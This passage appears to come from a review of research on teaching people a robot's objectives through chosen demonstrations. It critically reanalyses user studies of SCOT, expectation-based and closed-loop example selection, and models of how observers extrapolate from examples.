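The first study had 54 participants, 18 per group. Everyone saw two examples in the delivery and skateboard games and three in the two-goal game, because those were the sizes of SCOT's sets. To find less informative examples, Lee and colleagues sorted the possible demonstrations into six clusters by the size of their equivalence classes. The medium-information group saw examples from the third cluster and the low-information group from the fifth.

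| Examples | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| SCOT's set (maximum information) | 61% |
| Medium information | 65% |
| Low information | 67% |

Because the sets were the same size, the SCOT group didn't have the disadvantage of seeing fewer examples. Lee and colleagues also drew each group's examples from three different sets per game, so their result depends less on any one sequence than the driving study's did.

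The differences between the groups weren't significant (p = 0.30), but with only 18 people per group, this doesn't establish that the sets were equally good. The reported F statistic implies that participants' average scores had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from the SCOT group scoring about 14 points lower than the low-information group to scoring about 2 points higher. SCOT's examples could therefore have been considerably worse for people or no worse, but they are unlikely to have been much better.

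That is a poor result for sets built to leave no doubt about the objective. An ideal learner would have needed SCOT's set at least for the hard tests, where a slightly wrong weight leads to a wrong path. But Lee and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of the examples depended on test difficulty (p = 0.61).

Participants also tended to rate the more informative sets as less informative (rank correlation −0.28, p = 0.04). Lee's later comparison with numerical weights showed that people's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable, so these ratings are better evidence of how the examples felt than of what people learned.

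Lee and colleagues give two likely reasons for the result. Two or three examples may be too few for people, who can benefit from seeing a constraint more than once. The size of the equivalence class may also be an inaccurate measure of what people learn from an example, since it depends on comparisons with one-action alternatives that they may never consider.

### Adding more examples to SCOT's set

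The second study addresses the first of these reasons. Its 108 participants saw five examples per game, consisting of SCOT's examples and two or three more that are redundant for the ideal learner.

The design allows a comparison of the two studies on this point, though Lee and colleagues don't make it. They assigned all 162 people at random to nine groups of 18, three in the first study and six in the second, and drew the tests from the same pool. People who saw only SCOT's examples answered 61% correctly. The published averages imply about 64% for the six groups that saw additional examples. If scores varied as much in the second study as in the first, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −3 to +9 points.

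So adding two or three examples helped little, if at all. But half of the people in the second study saw sequences that Lee and colleagues had deliberately made cluttered and hard to compare, so the extra examples might have helped more if they had been presented better.

The study also varied which extra examples people saw, and in what order. Scaffolding, a common teaching technique, starts with easy material and builds up to harder material. One third of the participants saw examples ordered from low to high information. Another third saw the same examples in reverse order, and the rest saw only highly informative examples.

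The order of the examples made no apparent difference. The easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy groups both got 89% of the easy tests and 69% of the medium tests right. But this was a weak test of order. According to the paper, every sequence ended with SCOT's examples, and the hard-to-easy group saw the other group's examples in reverse. Both can be true only if SCOT's examples stayed at the end, in which case the two sequences differed only in the order of their first two or three examples.

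The sequences with only highly informative examples led to a different pattern:

| Tests | Building up from easy examples | Only highly informative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 85% |
| Medium | 69% | 62% |
| Hard | 34% | 46% |

Averaged over all the tests, these groups did equally well. The group with only informative examples did better by 12 points on the hard tests (p = 0.05) and somewhat worse on the others, though not significantly. Seeing close decisions seems to help people predict other close decisions. The evidence for the 12-point difference is borderline, but it goes against any general claim that informative examples don't work on people.

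Redundancy may help here. The group with only informative examples saw two or three more close decisions per game than SCOT's set contains, probably including some that supported the same tight constraints. Calculated again from the published averages, hard-test accuracy was only about 32% across the three groups in the first study, compared with 46% for this group. But the 32% combines the SCOT group with the groups that saw easier sets, because Lee and colleagues don't report hard-test scores for the SCOT group alone.

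People could also have got these results without inferring the weights any better. Hard test maps tend to resemble highly informative examples, and Lee and colleagues suggest that some participants may have copied what they had seen.

### Making the relevant difference easy to see

The clearest effect in the second study came from how the examples looked. Two demonstrations can imply the same constraint even if one map has a single patch of mud and the other has eight, most of them nowhere near the robot's path. SCOT rates them equally, so Lee and colleagues added two visual criteria. They preferred maps that looked similar to the previous one, so that any changes would stand out, and then maps with little irrelevant mud or other clutter.

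The delivery robot with a mud penalty of 3 can provide an ideal pair of examples. On the first map, a patch of mud blocks the direct route and going around it takes four extra steps, so the robot drives through. The second map is identical except for another patch behind the first. Driving through would now incur a penalty of 6, so the robot takes the detour. The first example shows that the penalty is at most 4, and the second that it is at least 2. Someone comparing the two can see that one added patch of mud changed the robot's route, without having to search the whole map.

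Half of the participants saw sequences that met both criteria as well as possible. The other half saw sequences that did the opposite, with cluttered maps that had little in common. On the hard tests, the first group got 45% right and the second group 31% (p < 0.001). The groups did not differ significantly on easy or medium tests, or in the overall average (p = 0.13).

A teacher who ignores appearance would probably choose sets between these extremes, so the gain from using the criteria in practice is likely to be smaller than 14 points. We also can't tell from the experiment whether similarity or simplicity was responsible, because Lee and colleagues always varied them together. Even so, sets that are about equally informative to an ideal learner can apparently differ a good deal in how much people learn from them.

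Oddly, people who saw the visually matched examples reported more mental effort and more puzzlement. Lee and colleagues partly attribute this to the wording of their questions, since one person rated the effort of remembering that quitting was possible. Similarity between examples can also cause confusion. Participants couldn't rewatch earlier examples, and one thought they had seen the same distance to the goal twice with two different outcomes. The robot's behavior would seem similarly inconsistent to an observer who missed the extra patch of mud in the ideal pair.

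No group in either study averaged more than 50% on the hard tests. Blind guessing would rarely produce an optimal path, so people had learned something. But an ideal learner could get every test right from the five examples in the second study. Lee and colleagues suggest that people inferred the weights only roughly, which is enough on an easy map but not on a hard one.

### Examples that contradict what people expect

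In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues tested their program that chooses examples by modeling what the observer expects. It tends to choose examples where the robot does something unexpected. They compared it with the 2021 method, which compares the robot's path with one-action alternatives and picks increasingly informative examples.

They recruited 216 people and analyzed 212. They replaced the two-goal game with a tiles game, in which the robot receives different penalties for crossing two kinds of tile. Participants saw five examples each in the delivery and tiles games and seven in the skateboard game, and they could now rewatch them before the tests. Within each game, every sequence ultimately narrowed the range of possible weights by the same amount, so an ideal learner would have finished with equally precise knowledge from any of them.

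People who saw the examples chosen to contradict their expectations got 83% of the easy tests right, compared with 90% for the baseline (p = 0.002). They did better than the baseline on the hard tests, with 44% against 37% (p = 0.048). The overall averages didn't differ significantly (p = 0.49).

The unexpected examples also took more work. People rated them as requiring more mental effort and watched each one 1.23 times on average, compared with 1.15 for the baseline. They then spent about 18% longer on each test. (Lee and colleagues give the times as 2.95 and 2.49 seconds, which seems too short for drawing a path and rating one's confidence, so the unit may be wrong.)

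The study had a second variable that changes how these results look. Half of each group first saw examples that involved only two features at a time, such as mud and steps, then recharging and steps, before any that involved all three. The others saw examples without this restriction. By itself, introducing the features gradually had no significant effect. But the four combinations look quite different:

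| How the program chose examples | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action alternatives | Without restriction | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action alternatives | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| The observer's expectations | Without restriction | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| The observer's expectations | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Only the people who saw unexpected examples without a gradual introduction did worse on easy tests. They got 75% right, significantly less than each of the other groups. People who saw examples chosen by the same method, but with a gradual introduction, did as well as the baseline group on easy tests and had the highest average on hard ones. The advantage on hard tests is too small to be sure of, and the overall differences among the four groups weren't significant (p = 0.12).

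Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples differed too much from what people expected. The table fits this explanation. A program that always picks the example that reduces uncertainty most will start with examples that give a lot of information about several weights at once. Restricting it to two features limits how much each early example can convey. Someone who misunderstands an information-heavy first example may not learn even the basic facts that easy tests require, such as whether mud is bad. But the gradual version wasn't easier overall, because its participants reported the most mental effort of all four groups.

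Without the gradual introduction, the program would have needed fewer examples than the other methods in the delivery and skateboard games. To keep the numbers equal, Lee and colleagues had it pick examples with only 70% of the maximum information gain. Even these less informative examples were apparently too demanding at the start.

In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the measure of test difficulty. A path may be optimal under many sets of weights but still be hard to predict if the observer considers few of those sets likely. The new measure therefore counts only the sets that both make the path optimal and seem likely to the observer. It also predicted performance well, with 86% correct on easy tests, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. It didn't separate the difficulty levels more sharply than the simpler measure did in 2021, although the games and tests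 were different. For the new measure, they assumed that participants knew after the examples whether each weight was positive or negative. They call this assumption conservative, but their next study suggests that it was optimistic.

### Testing people along the way

All of these programs fix the sequence in advance. If a participant misunderstands the second example, the program still picks the fifth as if everything had gone well. The 2024 closed-loop study by Lee and colleagues used tests to find out what people had missed. The program divides the constraints into lessons, such as the lower and upper limits on the mud penalty, and teaches each lesson as follows:

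1. It shows the examples for the lesson.
2. It asks the person to predict the robot's path on new maps.
3. If an answer is wrong, it shows the correct path next to the person's own.
4. It works out which constraint the wrong answer violates, then shows a visually simple example of that constraint and gives another test.
5. If that answer is also wrong, it continues with tests and corrections until the person gets one right.

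Step 4 deliberately adds redundant examples, but only for constraints the person has failed to apply, rather than repeating every example in a fixed set.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analyzed data from 68 in each of three groups. The full group went through all five steps. The partial group got the examples, tests and corrections, but no further examples or follow-up tests. The open group saw only examples, chosen by the 2022 method. Each example or test counted as one interaction. Every group had a median of 11 interactions in the delivery game and 22 in the skateboard game.

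They scored the final predictions by regret, the reward lost compared with the optimal path. Mean regret was 0.24 for the full group, 0.29 for the partial group and 0.42 for the open group. The full group's regret was 43% lower than the open group's (p = 0.027). Most of the difference came from the skateboard game, where the full group averaged 0.33 and the open group 0.62. In the delivery game, their averages work out to about 0.15 and 0.22.

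The open group had no tests, so all of its interactions were examples. It saw more examples than the full group but learned less from them. Once people have seen a reasonable number of examples, finding out what they misunderstood may be a better use of their time than showing them more.

It is less clear that the additional examples in step 4 helped. Regret was 0.13 lower in the partial group than in the open group, and another 0.05 lower in the full group. Neither difference was significant by itself. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the second difference that runs from a reduction of about 0.19 to an increase of 0.09. Tests with corrections could account for most of the benefit. However, in the skateboard game, the partial group rated the teaching as less usable than the open group did (2.64 versus 3.21 out of 5), and some of its members wanted more examples to clear up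 their confusion.

Lee's thesis adds two details that weaken the main result. First, the full group had to go before the others, because its median number of interactions determined how many they would get. Lee and colleagues therefore can't have assigned people at random among all three groups, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Second, they initially scored each answer as right or wrong, found no significant differences, and then chose regret as a finer measure. Regret is a reasonable measure, since a path that wastes one step shows more understanding than one that wastes five, but having two measures to choose from makes a p-value of 0.027 weaker evidence than it appears. Doubling it to correct for the choice gives 0.054.

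If the effect is real, people in the full group made less serious mistakes but perhaps not fewer of them. They didn't rate their understanding any higher than the others did, and one of them wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." The full group was also hardly better at stating the weights. In the delivery game, 40 of 68 people in the full group got all the signs right, compared with 34 of 66 in the open group. In the skateboard game, the figures were 37 of 68 and 36 of 66.

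### Later methods that use people's beliefs

Closed-loop teaching requires a model of one person's beliefs. When several people are watching, a single sequence has to suit all of them. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, extended the method to teams, such as an emergency crew that must quickly learn how a delivery robot handles rubble. Their program can choose examples for one member or for the whole team. When teaching the whole team, it models either what everyone believes or what at least one member knows.

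Teaching based on the team's beliefs took a more predictable amount of time, whatever the mix of fast and slow learners. Teaching based on individual beliefs left members' knowledge more even, especially in teams of beginners. All the learners were simulated, and they learned only from the robot, not from each other.

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe another way of choosing examples in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a volume of workshop papers. Their program samples objectives that the observer currently considers plausible and gives each possible action a score:

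score = P(action | true objective) ÷ average of P(action | sampled objective)

Suppose the robot would take a detour with probability 0.9 under its true objective. If the observer's sampled objectives give that detour an average probability of 0.3, the detour scores 3. If they give it 0.9, it scores 1. The program then plans a whole demonstration with a high total score. Like the 2022 method, it selects behavior the observer doesn't expect, but it uses soft probabilities instead of hard constraints. Unlike Huang and colleagues' program, it doesn't need a fixed list of candidate objectives.

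In a small gridworld with three goals, a simulated Bayesian observer inferred the goals' rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from ordinary optimal ones. Choudhury and colleagues leave testing the method on people and comparing it with earlier teaching methods such as SCOT to future work. Given the 2022 results, a study with people should check the easy predictions as well as the hard ones.

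*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis dated May 2025 that appeared online in August 2026, did test people. It used the closed-loop study's games and the partial group's mix of examples, tests and corrections, and it found the most common wrong answers in that study's records. On one delivery map, most of the people who answered incorrectly had sent the robot through mud it should have avoided, as if the penalty for mud were less than that for two steps. A two-step detour is meant to teach that the penalty is at least that large.

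The experiment had three groups. The first predicted the robot's path in each practice test, as before. The second also explained its predictions in writing. The third saw a common wrong path and had to explain the error and correct it. The third group's task comes from mathematics teaching, where working on other people's mistakes seems to help students remember the material later. The wrong paths reflected typical misconceptions, not each participant's own beliefs.

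Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned a day or so later for a second test. The groups didn't differ significantly in correct answers or regret on either day. The two groups that wrote explanations got slightly more answers right on the second test than on the first, while the other group got slightly fewer. The thesis presents this as a sign of better retention, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.59), and only 8 to 12 people per group came back. A proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps as many as 40, by the thesis's estimate.

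## How participants extrapolated from the examples

More examples of the same kind can help someone who infers the robot's objective imprecisely, but may not help someone who isn't inferring an objective at all. That person might find the example most similar to the new situation and expect the robot to repeat what it did there. Huang took this possibility seriously because people in the driving study who had only seen the car merge behind another car tended to expect it to do so every time. Someone who could work out the car's priorities shouldn't need to see every strategy.

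### Inference, copying or a mixture

Huang's 2019 thesis compares three ways of predicting whether the car will take a trajectory ξ in a new environment E. The first is the one that all the teaching programs assume. The observer asks how likely ξ is under each objective, and weights the answers by how much they believe in each objective after the examples:

inference(ξ) = sum over θ of P(θ | examples) × P(ξ | θ)

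Exemplar-based prediction skips the objective. The observer compares the new situation with each example, where the car took trajectory ξᵢ in environment Eᵢ:

exemplar(ξ) = sum over i of g(E, Eᵢ) × h(ξ, ξᵢ)

Here g is 1 if the two environments belong to the same class, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. The other factor, h, is 0 if the two trajectories follow different strategies, and otherwise depends on how far apart they are. (The thesis sets h equal to the distance, which would favor the less similar trajectory. Huang's explanation in words is the reverse, so the formula probably contains a slip.)

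The hybrid model takes the smaller of the two:

hybrid(ξ) ∝ min(inference(ξ), exemplar(ξ))

This describes a cautious observer, who expects a trajectory only if it both fits the car's apparent priorities and resembles something the car has done before. In the following invented case, the observer has seen the car merge behind but never ahead.

| Possible trajectory | Inference | Exemplar | Hybrid, rescaled | Average of the first two |
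|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, close to the other car | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Ahead, further away | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Behind, close to the other car | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Behind, further away | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Inference alone favors merging ahead, but the hybrid observer rules it out, and so makes the one-strategy error.

Huang averaged the confidence ratings from the driving studies within each group and correlated them with each model's predictions. The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.40 for the five approximate-inference observers and 0.40 for the exemplar model. The hybrids, one for each approximate observer, ranged from 0.40, no better than the exemplar model alone, to 0.61. The best hybrid therefore accounts for about 37% of the variation in the average ratings (0.61 squared), compared with 16% for the exemplar model.

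Huang concludes that participants relied on both kinds of reasoning. That may be right, but the comparison gives the hybrid model an advantage. Huang devised the model after seeing that people did better when the examples covered every strategy, then tested it on the same people's answers. Its exemplar part also uses environment classes and strategies that Huang defined by hand, and the tests were built around those same categories, so the differences that matter are already built into the model. Huang suggests that clustering could find the categories automatically, which would make the test fairer, especially with new participants.

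Averaging the ratings creates another problem. If half of a group inferred the car's priorities and the other half copied, the group's average could show signs of both even though nobody combined them. The last column of the table shows that such a group would still give merging ahead a probability of 0.3, whereas the hybrid gives it zero, so individual ratings could help tell the two apart. Huang also mentions that people might first predict the strategy and then the most likely trajectory within it, but doesn't fit a model of this.

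### What participants wrote about their reasoning

Comments from the 2021 gridworld studies also suggest that participants used a mixture of strategies. Lee and colleagues had expected people to infer rewards, but some described something closer to memorization. One participant wrote of "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage and matching the optimal movements". Another did infer rewards, working out that yellow squares were best avoided and guessing that crossing one lost two points.

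Two coders independently sorted 47 such comments into reward inference, imitation or unclear, and agreed on 79% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when coders agree completely, was 0.64. That is usually considered moderate to substantial agreement. The table combines both coders' labels.

| The comment described… | First study (2 or 3 examples per game) | Second study (5 examples per game) |
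|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | 32% | 68% |
| Imitation | 27% | 12% |
| Unclear | 41% | 20% |

Lee and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that people may copy when they have little to go on and begin to think about rewards once they know the game better. But the percentages imply that only 17 of the comments came from the first study, so a single comment changes its figures by about 6 percentage points. Fifteen participants wrote more than one comment, so the 47 comments came from at most 32 of the 162 participants.

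Comments were optional, and people who had worked out the rules may have been more willing to write them. Most comments came from a box for explaining ratings such as mental effort, not from a question about how people made their predictions. The tutorial may also have encouraged reward inference, since it listed the features that affected the score and had people practice with a live reward counter. Without the tutorial, imitation might have been more common.

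Individuals didn't always stick to one approach either. Of the 15 people who commented more than once, both coders thought that eight had reasoned the same way throughout and four had switched. They disagreed about the other three.

### When the examples don't match the reasoning

If some people infer and others copy, a set of examples designed for one group could fail the other. Lage and colleagues tested this in 2019 by giving people examples selected for either a simulated IRL observer or a simulated imitation observer.

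After passing a quiz on the instructions, each participant made three practice predictions and then nine more. The examples stayed on the screen beside the questions, so nobody had to remember them. Afterwards, Lage and colleagues asked everyone how they had made their predictions. One researcher sorted the answers and another checked the sorting, which is less reliable than having two people code the answers independently.

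| | HIV simulator | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Described reward inference | 1 person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for IRL | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV simulator, people saw bar charts of a patient's test results and predicted which drugs the agent would give. Nearly everyone did this by comparing charts. Few could have inferred the agent's goal instead, because that required knowing how each drug changes the results. Examples chosen for imitation worked significantly better here (p < 0.001), and people who saw the other set did only slightly better than guessing.

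That is the clearest evidence that a mismatch can hurt people, but it comes from one set of examples per method. Lage and colleagues deliberately picked sets and test questions on which matching helped the simulated observers, so other sets might show a smaller difference.

In the gridworld, the choice of examples made no significant difference (p = 0.24), but the way people reasoned apparently did. The 20 people who described inferring rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. The remaining 42 gave answers too vague to classify. Their accuracy, calculated from the published averages, was also about 27%, so most people who understood the agent well seem to have been among the 20. This doesn't prove that reward inference caused their success, because people who found the task easy would probably also find it easier to explain.

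Even the 20 participants who described reward inference didn't behave like the simulated IRL observer. On the same test questions, the observer's accuracy fell from 100% with its own examples to 22% with the imitation set, while these participants did about equally well with either set. They may have filled gaps in the evidence by guessing what an agent would plausibly want, such as reaching a blue square by the simplest path. Such guesses can be wrong. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile color.

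Lage and colleagues suggest letting people help select the examples, since even people in the same domain reason differently. But in a newer method, presented in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025), Choudhury and colleagues still treat the user as a Bayesian learner who infers rewards.

### Examples that seem chosen on purpose

The one-strategy error could also arise without noise or copying if passengers assume that somebody picked the examples to teach them. They would expect a helpful teacher to show the car merging ahead if it sometimes did, so they would take the missing example as evidence that it never does.

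Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this with two equations. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis:

P_teacher(examples | hypothesis) ∝ P_learner(hypothesis | examples)^α

The learner applies Bayes' rule, but uses the teacher's preferences as the likelihood:

P_learner(hypothesis | examples) ∝ P_teacher(examples | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

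A large α means the teacher nearly always picks the best set, while an α of zero means the teacher picks at random among sets that fit the hypothesis. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. Since each equation depends on the other, they start from random selection and alternate between the two equations until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose a passenger thinks the car either always merges ahead, always merges behind, or does both depending on traffic, and considers these equally likely. The passenger then sees the car merge behind twice. If the traffic was random and a car that does both merges behind half the time, such a car had a one in four chance of merging behind twice. The passenger therefore gives "both" a probability of 20% and "always behind" 80%. But a teacher whose car did both would rather show one merge of each kind. One round of the equations lowers the 20% to 12.5%, the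 next lowers it to 9%, and further rounds bring it towards zero.

With only one example, the assumption has no effect. The passenger's probability for "both" stays at one third, because no teacher could show two strategies in a single merge.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with rectangles on a board. Goldman and Kearns's learner, who isn't allowed to infer anything from how the teacher chose the points, needs six to identify a rectangle. Someone who assumes a helpful teacher needs only two, which they take to be opposite corners. In the experiment, people asked to teach a rectangle mostly put their inside points in its corners. Learners who were told that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves showed no significant tendency to do so. But the groups saw different points, so the comparison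 doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a teacher chose them. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum that avoids this problem. People tended to generalize differently depending on whether a knowledgeable or a naive person had supplied the examples, even though the examples were the same.

Passengers would have some reason to expect a contrast, because people who deliberately demonstrate something do provide one. In *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 conference paper posted online in 2026, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had people move across a grid where some tile colors were safe and others lost points. Half simply did the task, while the others also had to show a partner which colors were safe. Those showing a partner visited a wider variety of safe tiles and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited an average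 of 1.38 squares per round, compared with 0.10 for those who only did the task. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people to teach patterns by making necklaces. The teachers favored simple necklaces, and the same kind of model explains this preference because simple examples have fewer alternative interpretations.

In a later paper, *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed people routes from the tile task and asked which colors were safe. They told some participants that the demonstrator had been trying to communicate. This raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.14, enough to turn 80% correct into 82%, and made people more confident. Routes from demonstrators who had been trying to show the colors raised the odds by a factor of 1.5. So the demonstrator's behavior mattered more than whether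 observers were told about the intention, although some who weren't told may have assumed it anyway.

A robot teacher doesn't follow the convention. Huang and colleagues' original program left out a strategy whenever another example would teach their modeled observer more, so the absence of merging ahead from the examples wasn't evidence about whether the robot would do it. In describing the study, Huang doesn't mention telling participants how the examples were chosen, so they could have assumed almost anything about the selection.

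The assumption doesn't always produce the error, either. It did so above because the passenger thought in terms of habits. Suppose instead that an observer of the delivery robot considers three ranges for the mud penalty equally likely: below 2, between 2 and 4, and above 4. The teacher can show two maps, each offering either a two-step or a four-step detour around one patch. The observer sees the robot take two two-step detours, which rules out the lowest range and, before the assumption is applied, leaves the others at 50% each. If the robot also took four-step detours, the teacher would probably have shown one, so Shafto and colleagues' equations raise the probability of the middle range, the correct one, to two thirds. The assumption may therefore help an observer who can tell which situations would have been more revealing, even though it misleads one who only notices what the robot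 did.

### Telling the explanations apart

The one-strategy error doesn't by itself show that observers reason differently from the ideal learner, because the ideal learner can make it too. Suppose an observer thinks the mud penalty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The true penalty is below 4, so the robot will drive through mud to avoid a four-step detour. Before seeing any examples, the observer gives this a 40% chance. After seeing the robot take a two-step detour around mud, the observer correctly rules out penalties below 2, which lowers the chance of a penalty below 4 to 25% and moves the observer further from the right prediction.

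To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to start with one-sided examples and change something else. The table shows how often people should then wrongly expect the strategy they saw in the examples.

| Change to the experiment | Noisy inference | Copying | Assuming a teacher, and thinking in habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that the situations were random | No change | No change | Fewer errors |
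| Add examples that repeat the same constraint | Errors level off | Little change after the first example | More errors |
| Change the scenery but not the traffic | No change | Fewer errors, more guessing | No change |

In the second row, repetition brings a noisy observer closer to the ideal learner, whose error is determined by the one-sided evidence. Someone who assumes a teacher chose the examples sees each repeat as another time the teacher could have shown the other strategy but didn't. The third row holds only if people judge similarity partly by appearance.

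The first change would be the most informative because only one explanation predicts that it would have any effect. It also requires only different instructions. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues varied what they told participants about the selection. Huang's count of helpful examples does penalize more one-sided examples more heavily, as the teaching explanation would, but its good fit may not depend on that.

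The right fix depends on why passengers make the error. Passengers who assume that a teacher chose the examples could avoid it if told that the examples don't include everything the car does, but those who copy the examples would need to see the car merge ahead.
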